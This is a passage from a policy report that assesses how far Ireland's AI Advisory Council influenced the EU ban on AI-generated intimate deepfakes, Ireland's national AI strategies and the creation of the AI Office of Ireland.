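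The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was more concerned about the companies that supply these systems. Its executive chair, Jeremy Godfrey, told an Oireachtas committee in February that using AI in this way was a crime but deploying a system for that use was not, according to RTÉ's *Media regulator suggests tougher laws for AI deepfakes*. Police could pursue a user, and regulators could pursue a platform that failed to deal with illegal images, but neither could directly stop a company from offering the tool. He suggested banning the deployment of systems capable of producing such images, and possibly treating more chatbots as high-risk, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026). Like the Advisory Council, he wanted EU law to cover suppliers.

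### Did Ireland bring about the EU ban?

Before Ireland's presidency, the EU was already negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the EU AI Act and delay parts of it. On the day the Advisory Council published its advice, the European Parliament put an Irish member, Michael McNamara, in charge of steering the bill. He said he would explore a ban on the non-consensual generation of intimate images, according to The Clare Echo's *Work to begin banning AI enabled nudification*.

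France and Spain were the first governments to propose adding the ban to Article 5, in comments that the Council of the EU compiled on 11 February (Stieffatre, *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*). Ireland backed the idea in the next round of written comments, due by 26 February, and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. In the same round, Belgium and Slovenia attributed the proposal to Spain (Council of the EU, *(Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026). Finland objected that new prohibitions could delay the bill.

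EU governments added the ban to their draft common position in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the bill, according to Bertuzzi's *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (2026). When negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, Smyth called Ireland "a strong and determined advocate" of the ban in a Department of Enterprise statement (2026). The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*), two days before Ireland took over the presidency. The text was therefore already settled when the formal signing took place on 8 July, during Ireland's term.

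Ireland's support for the ban is well documented, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. The advice may well have shaped Ireland's position, because ministers accepted the recommendation about five weeks before Ireland made the same case in writing. But ministers were also reacting to a scandal that had alarmed governments across Europe, and might have backed the ban anyway. McNamara was more directly involved in the law than any Irish official whose role is on record, but he was acting for the European Parliament, not the Irish government.

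### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council set the ban to take effect from 2 December 2026. It is narrower than the one Godfrey suggested, which, read literally, would have covered almost any capable image generator. The EU ban prohibits companies from supplying a system if its purpose is to make the banned material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to make that material without significant technical changes.

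For adults, the ban covers only realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. The regulation's explanatory text excludes partly nude images that do not show intimate parts. A tool that put a real woman in a bikini would therefore probably fall outside the ban, even though X had restricted Grok from putting people in "revealing clothing" during the January scandal.

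The ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system to make the prohibited material, but the EU AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Irish law still determines whether someone commits an offence by making an AI-generated sexual image of a neighbour and showing it to nobody.

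## How far did they shape national AI strategy?

Ireland has updated its national AI strategy twice since 2021. The 2024 refresh came too early for the Advisory Council to have much effect on it. The new strategy of February 2026 contains several of the Council's ideas, most recognisably those on labour-market data and sexual deepfakes. The government narrowed or left out most of the Council's other proposals on business, energy and data.

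The order of events limits what the advice could have changed:

- June 2024: the Advisory Council completes its facial recognition paper.
- 6 November 2024: the government launches the 2024 refresh.
- 21 February 2025: the Advisory Council publishes the February 2025 report, with recommendations in six policy areas.
- 18 February 2026: the government publishes its new digital and AI strategy.
- 21 July 2026: the president signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, which creates the AI Office of Ireland.
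- October 2026: the Taoiseach plans a Cabinet committee on AI.

### The 2024 refresh

*Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), the refresh by the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, states that Scanlon "played an invaluable role in building public trust in AI" during her tenure as Ambassador, but gives no evidence that trust had risen. The past tense fits the likelihood that her post had lapsed that May.

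They also wrote that members of the Advisory Council had taken part in hundreds of events, interviews and panels since January, though this doesn't show what the members achieved. The Department promised to support the Council so that ministers could get quick, independent advice. It made the Council jointly responsible for a study of how AI could affect key sectors of the economy, and disclosed that the government had asked the Council to examine AI's effect on work.

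All of this work was still to be done. The Department did not attribute any policy in the refresh to advice from Scanlon or the Advisory Council, and the refresh did not mention facial recognition, the subject of the Council's first paper.

The main new actions probably had other sources. One was a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies test AI products with help from regulators. The EU AI Act already required member states to provide one. The Department also planned a National AI Research Nexus to give the state-funded AI research centres a common identity, because it thought their work lacked coherence. It also planned to add AI literacy to an existing national literacy plan and to build on the European Commission's guidelines for teachers in writing its own.

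Scanlon may have had informal influence through her seat on the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, which was advising the government on how to carry out the 2021 strategy. But the Department did not say in the refresh which ideas, if any, came from her.

### What the February 2025 report proposed

The Advisory Council presented its report to the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, and to Niamh Smyth, the new junior minister for AI. The Taoiseach also received a copy, according to the Government of Ireland's *Ireland’s AI Advisory Council report to Government*. Irish Legal News' *Ireland’s AI Advisory Council publishes landmark recommendations* shows that Burke and Smyth welcomed the advice but promised only to consider it.

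The AI Advisory Council began by warning that many forecasts may underestimate how fast AI will develop and how much it will change, because they assume that people will adopt it gradually, as they did earlier technologies. The Council wanted the government to plan for outcomes beyond those it expected.

Uncertainty also led the Advisory Council to its main proposal on work, a public "AI Observatory" that would publish data in real time. The council was confident that AI would reduce demand for some skills and create new kinds of job, but it did not know how total demand for labour or the distribution of income would change. Early signs might be hard to see, because few Irish firms had adopted AI and unemployment was low. A worker who lost a job to AI might quickly find another and never appear in the unemployment figures. The observatory would therefore track many things, including jobs,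 skills, investment, quality of life and public attitudes.

The Advisory Council promised fuller advice on skills and work "in due course". It is unclear whether that paper ever appeared.

For business, the Council wanted faster decisions on public funding, guided by panels of outside AI experts like those at Innovate UK, the British innovation agency. It also asked the government to open the planned sandbox quickly, with testbeds for several industries at the same time, and to create a start-up campus like Station F in Paris. A single AI Office would coordinate strategy across all government departments and set clear measures of success.

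The Advisory Council thought Ireland could host data centres for inference, which means running AI models for users, even though companies typically train those models at specialised sites elsewhere. But limits on the electricity grid and dependence on fossil fuels had halted data centre expansion. The Council proposed an AI Energy Council to find bottlenecks, speed up work on renewable power, storage and the grid, and help to heat homes for free with waste heat from data centres. The new body would also encourage public discussion of nuclear energy.

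The Advisory Council also regarded public data, such as media archives and health records, as a national asset for training AI. It suggested that Ireland propose changes to the EU's Open Data Directive so that public bodies could favour AI firms that come from Ireland or the EU or do significant research there.

A foreign multinational with a large laboratory in Dublin could meet that condition, so the preference might do little for small Irish firms competing with the biggest companies. The Council said that data sharing should preserve privacy but did not explain how, which is a serious omission for health records.

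Some members' employers could have gained from these proposals, since Amazon's cloud business runs data centres and OpenAI needs large amounts of training data. This does not make the proposals wrong. But the Council did not say who had drafted them, although it had done so for its paper on creative work, so readers could not judge whether those members had been involved.

### What the government adopted

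The new strategy is the Department of the Taoiseach's *Digital Ireland – Connecting our People, Securing our Future* (*Digital Ireland*). The government published it on 18 February 2026, with 20 objectives and 90 commitments. In the table, "adopted" means that the government committed to a measure, whether or not it has since delivered it.

| Recommendation of February 2025 | Government response | Result |
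|---|---|---|
| Public, real-time AI Observatory | Two observatories, on skills and on business use of AI, with no promise of public real-time data | Partly adopted |
| Expert panels for AI funding | None in the strategy; funding agencies could set them up without it | Unknown |
| AI start-up campus | A national accelerator programme for start-ups, but no campus | Not adopted |
| Fast sandbox and testbeds for several industries | First phase of a sandbox in 2026, with no parallel testbeds | Partly adopted |
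| Single AI Office | An office that coordinates regulators; the Department of the Taoiseach coordinates strategy | Partly adopted |
| AI throughout government | Training for public servants, an expert advice unit and research fellowships | Adopted |
| AI Energy Council | A plan for large energy users, but no such council | Not adopted |
| Preferential sharing of public data | No such policy | Not adopted |

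The planned National Skills Observatory is the best evidence that the February 2025 report influenced the strategy. The Advisory Council had asked for a body that "delivers data and insights" on subjects including "labour market dynamics" and "skills development". The government described the observatory, which will also cover AI, as one that "delivers data and insights on labour market dynamics and skills development". The strategy does not cite the report, but the similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence.

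The second body, the Observatory for Business AI Readiness, is due in early 2027. It would track how companies use AI, because the usual statistics can take too long to be published. Neither observatory covers the full range of topics the Advisory Council wanted, which included investment flows and public attitudes.

Better data would help ministers because the existing figures don't measure how many people are losing work. In the 2024 refresh, the Department cited studies suggesting that AI would affect about a third of employment in Ireland. In the new strategy, the government put the share "exposed" to AI at 63%. The two figures probably measure different things, since AI may help a worker in an exposed job instead of replacing them.

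The government did less about the Council's warning on forecasts. It acknowledged that AI's effect on work was uncertain and promised to review the strategy regularly. But it also quoted a long-term forecast of the kind the Council had warned against relying on. The forecast assumes that digital investment will continue on its existing trend for decades, in which case national income would grow by an average of 1.6% a year between 2025 and 2065. The strategy's own figures show how fast a trend can change, with the share of Irish enterprises using AI rising from 8.0% in 2023 to 14.9% in 2024.

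Several measures that match the Council's advice were already under way. The refresh had committed the Department to a sandbox three months before the February 2025 report. The Department had also planned AI pilot projects and training in the public service. The Council may have encouraged ministers to go further, but it did not introduce these ideas.

The same is true of energy. The government expects data centres to use more than 30% of Ireland's electricity by 2034. In January 2026 it published a Large Energy User Action Plan, which would direct new data centres and other heavy users to a limited number of suitable locations. The plan develops an approach from the refresh, in which the Department had promised to consider "green or renewable energy parks". The government now shares the Advisory Council's hope that Ireland will specialise in inference, but it did not set up an energy council,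 although the strategy includes a new industry-led council on semiconductors.

The government's approach to data conflicts with the Council's. The strategy endorses fair access to data under existing EU law and says Europe should reduce its technological dependence "in an open manner". A preference for local firms would be hard to reconcile with that policy.

### The AI Office of Ireland

The 139-section Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 gives Irish regulators powers to enforce the EU AI Act, including powers to receive complaints, ban or seize products, and impose fines. It also established the AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*, ministers welcomed Paul Byrne as the office's first chief executive. He came from the Medical Council,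 the doctors' regulator, where he had been in charge of education, innovation and AI.

EU law explains much of this. The EU AI Act required Ireland to name national authorities and a single point of contact, whatever the Advisory Council recommended. The Act did not require a new body, so ministers could have given the coordinating job to an existing regulator. The Advisory Council's support for a dedicated office may have helped persuade them to create one, though the government has not said so.

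The office also has a narrower role than the Council had in mind. It coordinates the regulators that enforce the EU AI Act, gives them access to technical experts and promotes the use of AI, but it does not run AI policy across government departments. The Council also cannot take credit for the office's independence, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had sought but the February 2025 report did not mention.

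Although the office is independent, it must both coordinate enforcement of the law and work to "drive AI innovation and adoption", a combination similar to the one the campaigners had criticised in the Department. Michelle Kearney, one of the office's seven board members, works for the Department and led the preparations for the office.

The other members the Department of Enterprise announced include Deirdre Ahern and Alan Smeaton, who had led the Advisory Council's work on facial recognition and education. They can now influence how the office operates, with Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, as chair. Their appointment shows that ministers valued their expertise, but it is not evidence that ministers followed the Council's advice.

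### Deepfakes in the new strategy

The Advisory Council's advice after the Grok scandal had a clearer effect on the strategy than most of the February 2025 report. The Council had published it only five weeks before the strategy came out. Three of the 90 commitments closely match its recommendations:

- to work with the European Commission on keeping the list of banned AI practices up to date;
- to support a public campaign on reporting AI-generated intimate images;
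- to review the classification of online harms to take account of AI.

The Council's influence is easier to document here because the coalition's leaders had already agreed to accept its key recommendations. Ministers promised only to consider the February 2025 report, so a reader has to infer its influence from similar wording a year later.

### What role does the Advisory Council have now?

The strategy gives the Advisory Council only one job, the review of online harms, which it is to share with the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. This suggests that ministers expected the Council to continue after its initial term, which had ended the month before. But the strategy makes no general promise of support like the one in the 2024 refresh. It does create an AI Advisory Unit, but despite its similar name, the unit would help public bodies use AI rather than advise ministers on policy.

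Under the strategy, the Department of the Taoiseach reports on progress to the Cabinet Committee on the Economy, Trade and Competitiveness. In October 2026 Martin took plans to Cabinet for a separate committee on the regulation and impact of AI, The Irish Times reported. A day later he announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace, according to *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (The Irish Times, 2026). The forum will cover issues that the government had asked the Advisory Council to examine two years earlier.

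In November, ministers were due to discuss a paper prepared for a Cabinet committee on AI in the public service. It argued that AI should lead them to rethink how government operates and should shorten waiting times, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). The Advisory Council had called for a similar change in February 2025. It is unclear whether the Council will have a role in the new committee or the workplace forum.
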